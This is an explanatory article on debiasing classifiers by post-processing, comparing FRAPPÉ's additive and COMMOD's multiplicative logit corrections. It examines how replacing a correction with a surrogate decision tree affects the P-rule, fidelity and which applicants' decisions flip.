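# Explaining a debiased model afterwards or building the explanation in: what surrogate decision trees do to fairness

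## What does it mean to explain a debiased model, during training or afterwards?

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to grant or refuse. If its decisions favour one group of people over another, its owner can debias it by changing the model or adjusting its output so that the groups fare more alike. The owner then needs to explain the change to the staff who work with the model, to auditors, and perhaps to an applicant whose decision is now different. The owner can give the change a readable form during training, or train it in whatever form works best and afterwards fit a simpler model to it, often a decision tree, for people to read. The simpler model may not reproduce everything the change did, including the improvement in fairness.

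### One lender, two groups

Suppose a bank has a model for personal loans that it trained only for accuracy. The model uses features such as income, existing debt and years in the current job to estimate the probability p that an applicant will repay. This is the base model, and the bank now wants to make its decisions fairer. The bank measures fairness between groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex.

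Debiasing methods often work on the logit, log(p/(1−p)), instead of the probability p itself. The logit is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.41 when p is 0.6, about −0.41 when p is 0.4 and about 2.20 when p is 0.9. If the bank lends whenever p is above 0.5, it lends exactly when the logit is positive. Logits are convenient for adjusting a model because a developer can add any number to a logit and still convert the result back into a probability between 0 and 1.

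Now suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the bank accepts 30 from group A and 60 from group B. Demographic parity would mean equal acceptance rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 0.30, where 0 is parity. The P-rule is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, where 1 is parity. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) writes the P-rule as the smaller of the two possible ratios between the groups, so it does not matter which group has the higher rate. The gap and the P-rule can give quite different impressions. A bank that accepts 3 in 100 from group A and 6 in 100 from group B also has a P-rule of 0.50, but a gap of only 0.03.

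People often treat a P-rule of 0.80 as the pass mark. The figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that US lending law does not adopt the rule, so for our bank it is only a researchers' convention. Its standing in employment is also uncertain, because the National Law Review reported that the federal employment agency's agenda listed a final action, projected for November 2026, to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines.

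Equalized odds instead requires the bank to accept good payers at the same rate in every group, and defaulters at the same rate in every group. To check this, the bank has to know who repaid. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) observes that demographic parity doesn't require that knowledge. Anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can work out the P-rule, as easily for a simple model that imitates the bank's model as for the bank's model itself. The two standards can also conflict. Narla cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that, except under narrow conditions, several common fairness measures cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ.

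### Correcting a model instead of retraining it

Developers can reduce a model's bias at three stages. Pre-processing methods change the data before training. In-processing methods change the training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing methods adjust the trained model's outputs without changing the model. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on the subject and found that 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing. Some publications fell into more than one category.

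Post-processing was the least studied of the three, at least up to 2022, but it is useful to an organisation with a model already in service, which may be unable to retrain it. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, mention owners who lack the computing power to retrain a large model, and owners who can query a model but have no access to its parameters or its training. Preferences can also change. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) argues for methods that let an owner adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy after deployment, which in-processing usually allows only through retraining.

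Organisations spend a good deal of time and money having domain experts test a model before they deploy it, as *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) points out. A model trained from scratch for fairness may differ from the old one in thousands of decisions that have nothing to do with fairness, and the experts would have to start again. US bank supervisors take a similar view of model changes in general. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before a model's first use, and its timing and nature vary with, among other things, the scope of the changes. The guidance is not binding and does not discuss fairness corrections, but it seems reasonable to infer that a bank will have less trouble getting a small, easily understood change through validation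 than a new model.

Post-processing isn't guaranteed to work. Narla tested one widely available method, which gives each group its own threshold, on data from several fields. The method narrowed the disparity in 9 of the 14 model-field pairings where the parity gap began above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where the gap began below 0.05. The five failures in the high-gap cases all reversed under one of two measurement checks, so they may be due more to small groups and overfitted thresholds than to the method. The near-parity cases are a better reason for caution, because a bank whose model is already close to parity could widen the disparity by correcting it.

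Group-specific thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's sensitive attribute when it decides, which may be impractical. A newer approach is to learn a correction term that depends on the applicant's ordinary features and combine it with the base model's logit. FRAPPÉ (Ţifrea and colleagues) adds the correction to the logit, while COMMOD (Di Gennaro and colleagues) multiplies the logit by it. The base model and its correction together form the debiased model.

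In the additive version, the bank would refuse an applicant with a base logit of −0.30 (a probability of 0.43) without a correction. If the correction for that applicant's features is +0.50, the logit becomes +0.20 (a probability of 0.55) and the bank lends. That applicant is a flip, a person whose decision differs between the base model and the debiased model. With the same correction, an applicant with a base logit of −1.50 ends at −1.00, and the bank still refuses. A correction can therefore change the P-rule only by moving applicants' logits across zero. If the debiased model accepts 45 of the 100 people in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B, the P-rule rises from 0.50 to 0.90, with at least 25 flips.

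### Reading the correction

At this point someone at the bank will ask who those 25 people are and what they have in common. Most work on explaining models deals with why a model made a given decision, whereas Di Gennaro and colleagues want to explain how the new model differs from the old one. If the correction is a neural network, nobody can get that explanation by reading its weights.

The usual remedy is a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the features. An applicant starts at the top, goes left or right at each question (a split) and ends up in a leaf. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path, so a tree of depth 2 has at most 4 leaves and a tree of depth 9 at most 512. A classification tree assigns everybody in a leaf the same class, while a regression tree assigns them the same number, the average of the training values in that leaf.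 Because a correction is a number, a regression tree is the natural choice for imitating it.

CART, the standard algorithm for growing such trees, works from the top down. It tries every feature and every cut-off and keeps the split that leaves the least squared error around the two averages, then repeats the search within each part until it reaches a depth limit or another stopping rule. For example, suppose six applicants have incomes of 20, 25, 30, 45, 50 and 60 thousand, and their corrections are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1. With no split, the best single number is the average, 0.4, and the squared errors add up to 1.00. Splitting between 25 and 30 thousand reduces the total to about 0.39, but splitting between 30 and 45 thousand reduces it to 0.04, so CART chooses the second split. The resulting tree has a depth of 1 and gives +0.8 to applicants with incomes below 37.5 thousand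 and 0 to everyone else.

A tree in this role is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the outputs of another model to describe or replace that model. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, which Dai and colleagues define as how similar the surrogate's predictions are to those of the model it imitates. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. If a tree and the bank's debiased model agree on 189 of the 200 applicants, fidelity is 94.5%. Fidelity can differ between groups. If the two agree on 91 of the 100 people in group A and 98 of the 100 in group B, the fidelity gap is 7 percentage points.

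A surrogate tree of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, made after training by a method that had no part in it. A self-explainable model's own structure is the explanation, because its designers constrained it to be readable during training. If the bank had insisted from the outset on a correction of the form "a constant, minus so much per thousand of income", the weights would already be the explanation people asked for, and the bank would not need to fit a surrogate. Di Gennaro and colleagues take this approach with COMMOD, partly because of the criticism, which they credit to Cynthia Rudin among others, that post-hoc explanations lack a connection with ground-truth data.

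Post-processing and post-hoc explanation are easy to confuse. Post-processing corrects a base model after it has been trained, while a post-hoc explanation comes after the training of whatever it explains, which may be the correction. COMMOD is a post-processing method, but it is self-explainable because its correction is readable from the start. Ţifrea and colleagues use the term "post-hoc module" for the correction itself, which adds to the confusion. A tree can serve as a post-hoc explanation, but one that a developer trains directly on the data, with a fairness penalty, is as self-explainable as a linear formula.

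### A tree that describes and a tree that decides

Once the bank has its surrogate, it can include the tree in the documentation and leave the debiased model running, or it can remove the original correction and run the tree in its place.

Suppose that the tree, if the bank ran it, would accept 36 people from group A and 52 from group B, a P-rule of 0.69. (The figures are invented, and match the 11 disagreements above.)

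| What the bank does | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | P-rule of the actual decisions | P-rule worked out from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the base model | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | no tree |
| Runs the debiased model | 45 | 50 | 0.90 | no tree |
| Runs the debiased model, publishes the tree | 45 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Runs the tree in place of the correction | 36 | 52 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the tree is used only to describe the model, every applicant gets the same decision as before and the P-rule stays at 0.90. But an auditor who had only the tree would estimate the P-rule at 0.69 and might conclude that the correction had largely failed. If the tree is used to make the decisions, the published explanation is exactly right because it is the rule in use, but nine people in group A lose their loans.

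An explanation can also make a model look fairer than it is. Dai and colleagues describe a model that accepts members of one group when some feature exceeds 6 and members of the other when it exceeds 5. If the groups are equal in size, an explanation method optimized only for fidelity will put the boundary at around 5.5, which is wrong for both groups. If one group is a minority, the boundary moves towards the majority's. Their illustration uses LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around individual cases. With a minority of 27%, LIME drew a boundary much closer to the majority's 5. A reader of that explanation would see a single rule for everyone, although the model applies a different rule to each group. Dai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately built models or explanations that made an unfair model look fair, at high fidelity.

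A wrong description can cause harm through the people who act on it. A regulator may clear a model that deserves a challenge, and a bank may drop a correction that was working.

Dai and colleagues propose calling a surrogate fairness-preserving if a fairness measure computed from its predictions differs by no more than a small tolerance ε from the same measure computed from the model's. For our bank, the P-rule is 0.90 for the model and 0.69 for the tree, a difference of 0.21. The result is the same whether the bank uses the tree to describe the model's decisions or to make the decisions itself, so it is easy to overlook that the difference is an error in the explanation in the first case and a loss of fairness for applicants in the second.

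An organisation that lets the tree make the decisions, despite the loss of fairness, probably does so mainly because an explanation that may be wrong is of limited use to an auditor. A tree that makes the decisions also describes them accurately. That could well be worth some loss of fairness, depending on how much. A bank that publishes a tree but still decides with the debiased model doesn't give up that fairness, but its explanation may be wrong.

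Di Gennaro and colleagues used trees in both ways. They trained trees of limited depth to predict which cases each method had flipped, as a measure of how easily people could understand the flips. Those trees did not affect any decisions. In a separate experiment, they fitted a tree to FRAPPÉ's additive correction and reported the P-rule of FRAPPÉ and the tree together. They do not say how they combined the two, but the combination can have a different P-rule from FRAPPÉ's only if the tree's output replaces the correction and is added to the base model's output. They concluded that making a correction readable afterwards reduces fairness more than building the readability in. Taken literally, this holds for a tree whose output is used to make decisions. A bank that kept FRAPPÉ running and put the same tree in its manual would lose no fairness, although the manual might be wrong about whom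 the correction helps.

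## How do FRAPPÉ and COMMOD make an existing model fairer?

FRAPPÉ adds its correction to the logit, while COMMOD multiplies the logit by its correction. This difference has a large effect on which applicants get a different decision. With either method, the bank needs applicants' sensitive attributes to train the correction, but not to decide on a loan.

### FRAPPÉ adds a term to the logit

Ţifrea and colleagues write the debiased model as

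f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

where x stands for a person's features, f_base(x) is the base model's logit and T(x) is the correction. To find T, a developer minimises

(average distance between f_base + T and f_base) + λ × (fairness penalty)

For a classifier, the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero if T is zero for everyone. The fairness penalty can be any quantity that grows as the groups' outcomes move apart, such as the difference between their average predicted probabilities. λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at zero, the best T is zero and the bank keeps its old model. The bank can train T again at several values of λ and choose among the resulting models. The ones that no other model beats on both fairness and accuracy form the Pareto frontier.

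The distance term penalizes some flips much more than others. Raising an applicant's logit from −0.30 to zero adds about 0.01 to the KL divergence, while raising it from −1.50 to zero adds roughly twenty times as much. Other things equal, changing decisions that were close calls narrows a gap with the smallest penalty. But T has to be a single function of the features, so it can't be adjusted separately for each close call.

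The distance term needs no record of who repaid, and only the penalty needs sensitive attributes, which helps when few people have disclosed their group. Ţifrea and colleagues tested FRAPPÉ on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The group of people with known sensitive attributes was as small as 0.1% of the size of the full training set. With so few, in-processing barely beat a naive method that replaces some predictions at random with the favourable outcome. FRAPPÉ reached a similarly small gap between the groups and kept its prediction error low.

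### Why closeness to the base model can stand in for accuracy

FRAPPÉ minimises distance from the base model, whereas in-processing minimises prediction error. Ţifrea and colleagues prove that minimising this distance protects accuracy for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, which pass a weighted sum of the features through a fixed function.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model must predict the same number for three people whose true values are 1, 2 and 6. The best prediction is 3, with squared errors of 4, 1 and 9, which total 14. If a fairness penalty lowers the prediction to 2, the squared errors become 1, 0 and 16, which total 17. The increase of 3 is the squared distance between the two predictions, counted once for each person. The same holds for any other prediction, so anyone who knows its distance from 3 can calculate the loss of accuracy without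 looking at the true values again.

The general proof follows the same path. Write the model's weights as θ and suppose that the prediction loss has the form F(θ) − θ·G(x, y), where y is the true outcome and F is a strictly convex function. Only G involves the outcomes. The base weights θ_base minimise the average loss, so the gradient of F at θ_base must equal the average of G. Now measure distance from the base model by the Bregman divergence,

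D(θ, θ_base) = F(θ) − F(θ_base) − ∇F(θ_base)·(θ − θ_base)

and replace the gradient with the average of G. What comes out is the average prediction loss plus a constant that does not depend on θ. If λ times the same penalty is then added to both, the in-processing and post-processing objectives still differ only by that constant, so they have the same solution for every λ and every penalty.

This equivalence is exact only if the base model and the debiased model are both generalized linear models on the same features, and the base model has fully minimised its loss. It is not guaranteed for a bank whose base model is a neural network or a random forest. The proof also doesn't limit the number of flips.

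### How simple the additive correction can be

Where the proof doesn't apply, the evidence for FRAPPÉ is experimental. Ţifrea and colleagues used a neural network with three layers of 128 units as the base model and made T linear, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. They compared this with in-processing methods that retrained the whole network. They tested on Adult, two datasets of school exam results, and COMPAS, a set of US defendants' records that researchers use to predict reoffending. The Pareto frontiers were about the same for demographic parity and for equal opportunity, which compares error rates among people with the same true outcome. FRAPPÉ was also much faster, taking 11.7 minutes for one set of 80 training runs on Adult, including the base model, compared with 85.4 minutes for in-processing.

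In-processing limited to linear models did worse than FRAPPÉ with a linear T. So the prediction task needed a complicated model, but the change that made the model fairer could be simple. In FRAPPÉ's comparisons with other post-processing methods, though, a T with one hidden layer of 64 units could reach a better frontier than a linear T.

FRAPPÉ did less well in an outside comparison. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, tested it against their own method, which takes a weighted average of the base model and a simpler one. On Adult, neither method was consistently better. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, their method reached smaller demographic parity gaps than FRAPPÉ and lost fairly little accuracy. On credit card default data, where the gap was small to begin with, FRAPPÉ barely narrowed it and lost accuracy.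 The comparison may favor Zhao and Ng's own method, but the credit card result fits Narla's finding that corrections help least near parity.

Ţifrea and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the value of T and each feature, among people with the same sensitive attribute. T correlated strongly with marital status and relationship on Adult, and with the number of prior offences on COMPAS. These features also predict the outcome. A method that gives each group its own threshold would show no such correlations, because it treats everyone in a group alike. T also correlated with the sensitive attribute, as expected of a correction trained to close a gap between groups. For this analysis, T was a small neural network instead of a linear function. The published correlations are absolute values, so we can't tell from them whether more prior offences raised or lowered the correction.

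### COMMOD multiplies the logit

Di Gennaro and colleagues define the debiased model's probability as

g(x) = σ(r(x) · logit f(x))

where f(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the correction and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a logit back into a probability. If r is 1, nothing changes. If r is 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and if r is 2 it becomes 0.99, but the decision is the same in both cases. Only a negative r carries the logit across zero.

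A developer trains r by minimising the average of

L_Y − λ_fair · L_S + λ_ratio · (r − 1)² + λ_concepts · L_concepts

L_Y, the accuracy term, is the cross-entropy between g(x) and the true outcome. It is large when the model gives a high probability to something that didn't happen. COMMOD therefore requires data on who repaid, which FRAPPÉ's distance term doesn't use.

The fairness term, L_S, is the prediction error of an adversary, a second neural network trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the corrected logit. Because of the minus sign, training favours an r that makes this error large. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed this technique in 2018. If no adversary could do better than guessing, the corrected scores would carry no information about group membership, and the groups would have equal acceptance rates at any threshold. For equalized odds, the developer also gives the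 adversary the true outcomes.

The stated aim of the term (r − 1)² is to limit the share of people whose decision flips. That share changes in jumps, but gradient-based training needs something smooth, so the term uses the squared distance of r from 1 as a rough substitute. Every flip adds a penalty of more than 1, because r has to fall below zero, but an r of 3 adds a penalty of 4 without changing any decision. The penalty is also the same for a close call as for a firm refusal, so it does not favour flipping close calls as FRAPPÉ's distance does. The term does reduce flips in practice. In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024) described a forerunner of COMMOD and varied λ_ratio on Law School, a dataset from a national study of bar passage. The values of r bunched around 1 when λ_ratio was higher and spread into negative numbers when it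 was lower.

L_concepts is meant to make the correction readable. Instead of going directly from features to r, COMMOD first combines the features into a few "concepts", each a weighted sum of features, and then takes a weighted sum of the concepts. One part of L_concepts is a lasso penalty, which pushes small weights to zero so that each concept involves few features. The other part discourages concepts from duplicating each other. (The paper defines this part as a sum of cosine distances, but minimising distances would make the concepts more alike, so it presumably means cosine similarities.)

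Training goes through the data in small batches. For each batch, the program

1. converts the base model's probabilities into logits;
2. computes r for each person and multiplies the logit by it;
3. passes the result to the adversary, which may get some extra training first;
4. adds up the four terms, and adjusts the weights in r to reduce the total and the adversary's weights to reduce L_S.

Developers have to choose the three λs, and their choice strongly affects the results. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained COMMOD with 20 random seeds and various settings, then tried to predict the results from the base model's accuracy and fairness and from λ_ratio and λ_fair. These four numbers explained 96% of the variation in distance from the base model, 99% in accuracy and 97% in fairness, so chance in the training of r seems to have little effect.

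### Two linear layers make one plane

The steps from features to concepts and from concepts to r are both linear, with no activation function between them. Activation functions normally let a neural network represent curves. Without one, the two steps amount to a single linear step.

For example, suppose that the bank's version of COMMOD learns two concepts:

- concept A = 0.02 × income in thousands + 0.05 × years in the job
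- concept B = 0.05 × years in the job

and that r = A + B − 0.6. Substituting the concepts gives r = 0.02 × income + 0.10 × years − 0.6. This is negative whenever income plus five times the years in the job comes to less than 30. Someone who earns 20 thousand and has been in the job for a year scores 25 and is flipped. Someone who earns 40 thousand with two years in the job scores 50 and is not.

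On a chart of income against years, the flipped applicants all lie on one side of a straight line. With more features, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane. Adding concepts doesn't change this, because any number of them combine into one set of weights. The concepts affect which weights training produces and how people read them, but not the kind of rule that r can express.

A linear r seems to work nearly as well as a more complex one. On the Law School dataset, Di Gennaro and colleagues found about the same balance of fairness and accuracy with a linear r as with two or three hidden layers. Ţifrea and colleagues found much the same for T.

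It is unclear what r takes as input. In the main text and the appendix's pseudocode, r takes only the features. But the appendix's written account of training adds the base logit as a second input, and in the 2024 version the debiased model as a whole was a function of both the features and the base model's score. If r does take the base logit, the boundary is still flat in the features when the base model is a logistic regression, as it was in the experiments, because the logit is then a weighted sum of the features. With a neural network as the base model, the boundary could bend, and nobody could tell which side a person was on without running the base model. In what follows, r takes only the features.

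### Whose decisions change

An additive correction flips a decision only if it has the opposite sign to the base logit and a larger magnitude. A multiplicative correction flips a decision whenever r is negative, however large the base logit is. The table shows both rules applied to four invented applicants.

| Base logit | T | Base logit + T | Flipped by T? | r | r × base logit | Flipped by r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
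| −0.30 | +0.50 | +0.20 | yes | −0.20 | +0.06 | yes |
| −1.50 | +0.50 | −1.00 | no | −0.20 | +0.30 | yes |
| +0.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 | no | −0.20 | −0.16 | yes |
| −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | no | +0.40 | −0.12 | no |

Three of these applicants have the same T of +0.50, but it changes the decision for only one of them. So even if T is a short formula that anyone can follow, a reader can't tell from T alone whose decision changes. The reader also needs each applicant's base logit, which may come from a model that nobody can interpret. This limits any explanation of FRAPPÉ that describes only T, including the tree that Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted to T.

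In COMMOD, the sign of r identifies which decisions flip, but whether a flipped applicant gains or loses a loan depends on what the base model had decided. The applicant in the third row had a comfortable acceptance and is now refused. A positive T in FRAPPÉ can never turn an acceptance into a refusal, but a negative r in COMMOD reverses acceptances and refusals alike. How often applicants lose loans this way depends on where the plane lies. If the base model refused nearly everyone on the flipped side, nearly all the flips will be in the applicants' favour. In an example from the 2024 version on Law School, most changes went from a negative decision to a positive one, although r was a network with hidden layers there.

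Multiplying by a negative number also reverses the order of the people whose decisions it flips. The applicant at −1.50, whom the base model refused firmly, ends up with a higher logit than the applicant at −0.30, who was a close call. The formula allows this, but if the firm refusals were mostly right, the accuracy term will heavily penalize an r that does it, so training should move the plane away from such people.

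When the base model is a logistic regression, for example, a plane separates the people it accepts from those it refuses. Adding a linear T produces another logistic regression with a different plane, and the decision flips for people between the two planes. Multiplying by a linear r keeps the old plane and adds a second one, which crosses the first unless they are parallel. The bank then accepts people in two opposite regions, where the base logit and r are either both positive or both negative. This is an odd shape for a lending rule, but the flips are easier to describe, because they affect everyone on the side of the second plane where r is negative.

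### How many decisions change

Di Gennaro and colleagues also proved that when a fixed number of flips is too small to reach parity, using all of them on one group gives the highest P-rule. For example, if the bank that accepts 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B is allowed 20 flips, accepting 20 more people from A gives a P-rule of 50/60, or 0.83. Refusing 20 more from B gives 30/40, or 0.75, and ten of each gives 40/50, or 0.80. The result doesn't account for accuracy, and a bank could apply it directly only if it knew each applicant's group, so it is more useful as a benchmark than as a method.

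To compare the methods, they trained each one many times on Law School and COMPAS with different settings, using race as the sensitive attribute and a logistic regression as the base model. They sorted the models into bands of similar P-rule and similar accuracy, and averaged the share of test cases whose predictions flipped within each combination of bands. The table shows combinations in which both FRAPPÉ and COMMOD had models.

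| Dataset | P-rule | Accuracy | Flipped by FRAPPÉ | Flipped by COMMOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | below 0.559 | 0.755 or more | 3% | 1% |
| Law School | 0.559 to 0.721 | 0.671 to 0.729 | 16% | 10% |
| Law School | 0.721 to 0.872 | 0.671 to 0.729 | 18% | 13% |
| Law School | 0.872 or more | 0.671 to 0.729 | 21% | 18% |
| COMPAS | below 0.735 | 0.654 or more | 18% | 1% |
| COMPAS | 0.735 to 0.770 | 0.624 to 0.639 | 24% | 9% |
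| COMPAS | 0.770 to 0.806 | 0.624 to 0.639 | 21% | 5% |

In one further combination, which contained the least accurate models, both methods flipped the predictions for 24% of people on Law School, while on COMPAS FRAPPÉ flipped 28% and COMMOD 20%. So COMMOD never flipped more predictions than FRAPPÉ, and on COMPAS it usually flipped far fewer.

The top row for each dataset is weaker evidence than the others because its bands include the uncorrected base model, which flips no predictions. A flip rate of 1% there may only mean that many of the COMMOD models had hardly been corrected. (The base model had a P-rule of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.80 on Law School, and a P-rule of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.66 on COMPAS.) The bands are also wide, so two methods in the same row can differ in fairness, and most of these results come from a single random seed. Di Gennaro and colleagues write that COMMOD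 consistently made fewer changes than its competitors. This is nearly right, but among the least accurate Law School models, LPP, another post-processing method, flipped 23% and COMMOD flipped 24%.

Although COMMOD flipped fewer predictions than FRAPPÉ, it balanced accuracy and fairness about as well on Law School and better on COMPAS.

### An example from COMPAS

Di Gennaro and colleagues give one worked example, a COMMOD model with two concepts trained on COMPAS. It raised the P-rule from 0.60 to 0.78 and flipped the predictions for 8% of the test cases, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. With only two possible predictions, every flip either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the drop in accuracy implies that about 6% of cases went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, as measured against the recorded outcomes.

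One concept mainly picked out older defendants, and the other responded chiefly to a particular drug charge. COMMOD flipped the base model's decision for everyone in the age concept's segment. It flipped nobody else, so decisions in the drug-charge segment were unchanged. A reader could sum up the whole correction as reversing the base model's decisions for a certain set of older defendants. This is about as short as an explanation of a debiased model can get, though there are objections to how readable COMMOD is in general.

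The weights are harder to follow. Di Gennaro and colleagues say that the age concept, with a weight of +0.41, contributes positively to flips. But under their formula, a positive weight on a concept that rises with age would raise r and make flips less likely. In the 2024 version, negative weights push towards a flip instead. They may have switched the sign convention for the example, whose findings they call preliminary.

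## What happened when a decision tree replaced the fairness correction?

Di Gennaro and colleagues wanted to show that an organisation can't get small, readable changes just by adding an explanation tool to an existing debiasing method. FRAPPÉ was a natural choice for the test because it already keeps the debiased model close to the base model. They fitted a CART tree to FRAPPÉ's additive correction and compared the P-rule of this combination with that of COMMOD. They concluded that adding readability afterwards "heavily degrades fairness", whatever the depth of the tree.

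Di Gennaro and colleagues report the experiment in one paragraph and one chart in an appendix. It is the most direct evidence on how replacing a fairness correction with a decision tree affects fairness, but they left out some important details.

### The data and the base model

The experiment used the Law School dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute. The data come from a Law School Admission Council survey of US law students. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a version with 20,798 students from 163 law schools and 12 attributes, including admission test (LSAT) scores, grades, family income and whether the student passed the bar exam at the first attempt. In that version, 92.1% of white students passed, compared with 72.3% of the others.

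Di Gennaro and colleagues used 70% of their data for training and 30% for testing. Their base model, a logistic regression, had an accuracy of 0.7970 and a P-rule of 0.2764.

These figures don't fit the version with 20,798 students. About 89% of those students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.89. The survey's logistic regression, also with a 70/30 split, reached 0.91, and its error rates imply a P-rule of about 0.80. Di Gennaro and colleagues almost certainly used another version of the data or a different outcome. Their 2024 paper shows a Law School tree that splits on a feature called "cluster", which is not among the survey's 12 attributes. They may have used the version in *On the Fairness ROAD* (2023), a paper by some of the same people. That version has only 1,823 applicants and 10 features.

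### Swapping in the tree

Di Gennaro and colleagues started from a FRAPPÉ model and a COMMOD model with comparable accuracy, fairness and numbers of flips. They don't spell out how they put the tree in place of FRAPPÉ's correction, but the natural procedure is to

1. calculate FRAPPÉ's correction T(x) for each person in the training set;
2. fit a regression tree of a given depth to those numbers;
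3. find the leaf that each person in the test set falls into, and read off its value;
4. add that value to the person's base logit, and give a positive decision if the sum is above zero;
5. calculate the P-rule of these decisions.

Step 2 uses neither race nor the base logit. It fits the tree to approximate T on average, and nothing in the fit favors keeping the flips that narrowed the gap between the groups.

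The chart compares COMMOD with trees of depth 2 to 9. It also has a label, "max_depth=None", which Di Gennaro and colleagues don't discuss. In scikit-learn, the software library that supplied the base model, this setting removes the depth limit, so a tree can copy the correction almost exactly on its training data.

The agreement across the eight depths is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent results would be. CART builds trees from the top down, so a tree of depth 3 normally begins with the same splits as the tree of depth 2 and adds more below them. The trees also seem to imitate a single FRAPPÉ model, so if that model were unusually hard to copy, the results at all eight depths would be worse.

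### How much fairness did the tree cost?

Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report P-rule values for this experiment in the text, but the chart's scale runs from about 0.60 to 0.85, which sets rough limits on the loss.

If the base model was the same as in the main experiments, its P-rule was 0.28, so even a tree at the bottom of the scale, 0.60, would have left the decisions much fairer than before debiasing. The loss would be greatest if COMMOD were at 0.85 and the tree at 0.60. COMMOD would then have raised the P-rule by 0.57 and FRAPPÉ with the tree by 0.32, about 56% as much. Plotting software usually fits the scale to the data, so the worst tree may have been close to 0.60.

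So "heavily" seems fair if the comparison is with COMMOD, but the tree may still have kept more than half of the improvement over the base model. A bank that had done nothing about fairness would gain a lot from using the tree. But a bank that required a P-rule of at least 0.80 might find that FRAPPÉ met that minimum and the tree didn't.

The chart has no line for FRAPPÉ without a tree, so readers can only estimate the loss by comparing the tree with COMMOD and assuming that FRAPPÉ and COMMOD started level. Di Gennaro and colleagues say that the two methods were comparable, but not how close. If they used the bands from their main experiments, one of which runs from a P-rule of 0.721 to 0.872, FRAPPÉ without the tree could have been up to 0.15 below or above COMMOD. The loss from the tree would be much smaller than the chart suggests if FRAPPÉ started that far below COMMOD, and larger if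 it started above.

They also don't report the accuracy of FRAPPÉ with the tree. This gap matters because fairer models tend to be less accurate on this dataset. The base model had an accuracy of 0.80, while the debiased models in the two fairest bands of the main comparison had accuracies below 0.73. A tree that undid some of FRAPPÉ's flips might also have recovered some accuracy. The result could then resemble FRAPPÉ trained with a smaller λ, the weight on its fairness penalty. That model would be less fair, but not necessarily less accurate for its level of fairness. The bank could perhaps make up for the lost fairness by choosing a larger λ before fitting the tree. But if the tree reduced both fairness and accuracy, Di Gennaro and colleagues would have a stronger case than the one they made.

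They don't report fidelity or the number of flips for the tree either. Without fidelity, we can't tell whether the trees copied FRAPPÉ poorly, or copied it well but made their few mistakes where they hurt fairness. These two problems would need different remedies.

### A tree against a linear formula

Di Gennaro and colleagues attribute the loss to adding interpretability post hoc. But COMMOD and the tree differ in more than when they became readable. COMMOD's correction is a linear formula instead of a tree, and its training included a fairness term, which the tree's didn't. To separate the two differences, an experimenter would need all four of these combinations:

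| Form of the correction | Fitted to copy an existing correction | Trained with a fairness objective |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | not tested | COMMOD |
| Decision tree | FRAPPÉ with CART | not tested |

The experiment compares two opposite corners of the table. If a tree trained with a fairness objective matched COMMOD, the surrogate tree's worse result would be due to the missing objective rather than the tree form. If a linear copy of FRAPPÉ's correction matched COMMOD, then fitting an explanation afterwards would be harmless, at least when the explanation had the right form. COMMOD also multiplies the logit while FRAPPÉ adds to it, a difference the table omits.

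It is unclear what kind of function T was in the tree experiment. In another experiment on Law School, Di Gennaro and colleagues trained FRAPPÉ with a linear network of the same design as COMMOD's, but they don't say whether they did so for the tree experiment. Ţifrea and colleagues used both linear functions and small neural networks, and didn't test on Law School, so their paper doesn't settle the question.

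If T was linear, it was already as readable in form as COMMOD's correction, and the bank didn't need a tree. An ordinary linear regression fitted to T afterwards would recover the formula exactly, giving a post-hoc explanation that leaves the P-rule unchanged. The whole loss of fairness in the experiment would then come from using a tree to approximate a linear function.

In the experiment with the linear network, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that COMMOD's concepts were sparser than FRAPPÉ's and overlapped less, meaning that fewer features appeared in both concepts with the same sign. (Their sparsity formula counts the weights above 0.01, so a higher count should mean a less sparse model, but the chart marks higher as better.) They might therefore argue that a linear FRAPPÉ is harder to read than COMMOD. But that argument is about the length of the formula, and a developer could add a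 lasso penalty to FRAPPÉ's T as easily as to COMMOD's r. It doesn't explain why anyone would replace a linear formula with a tree of up to 512 leaves.

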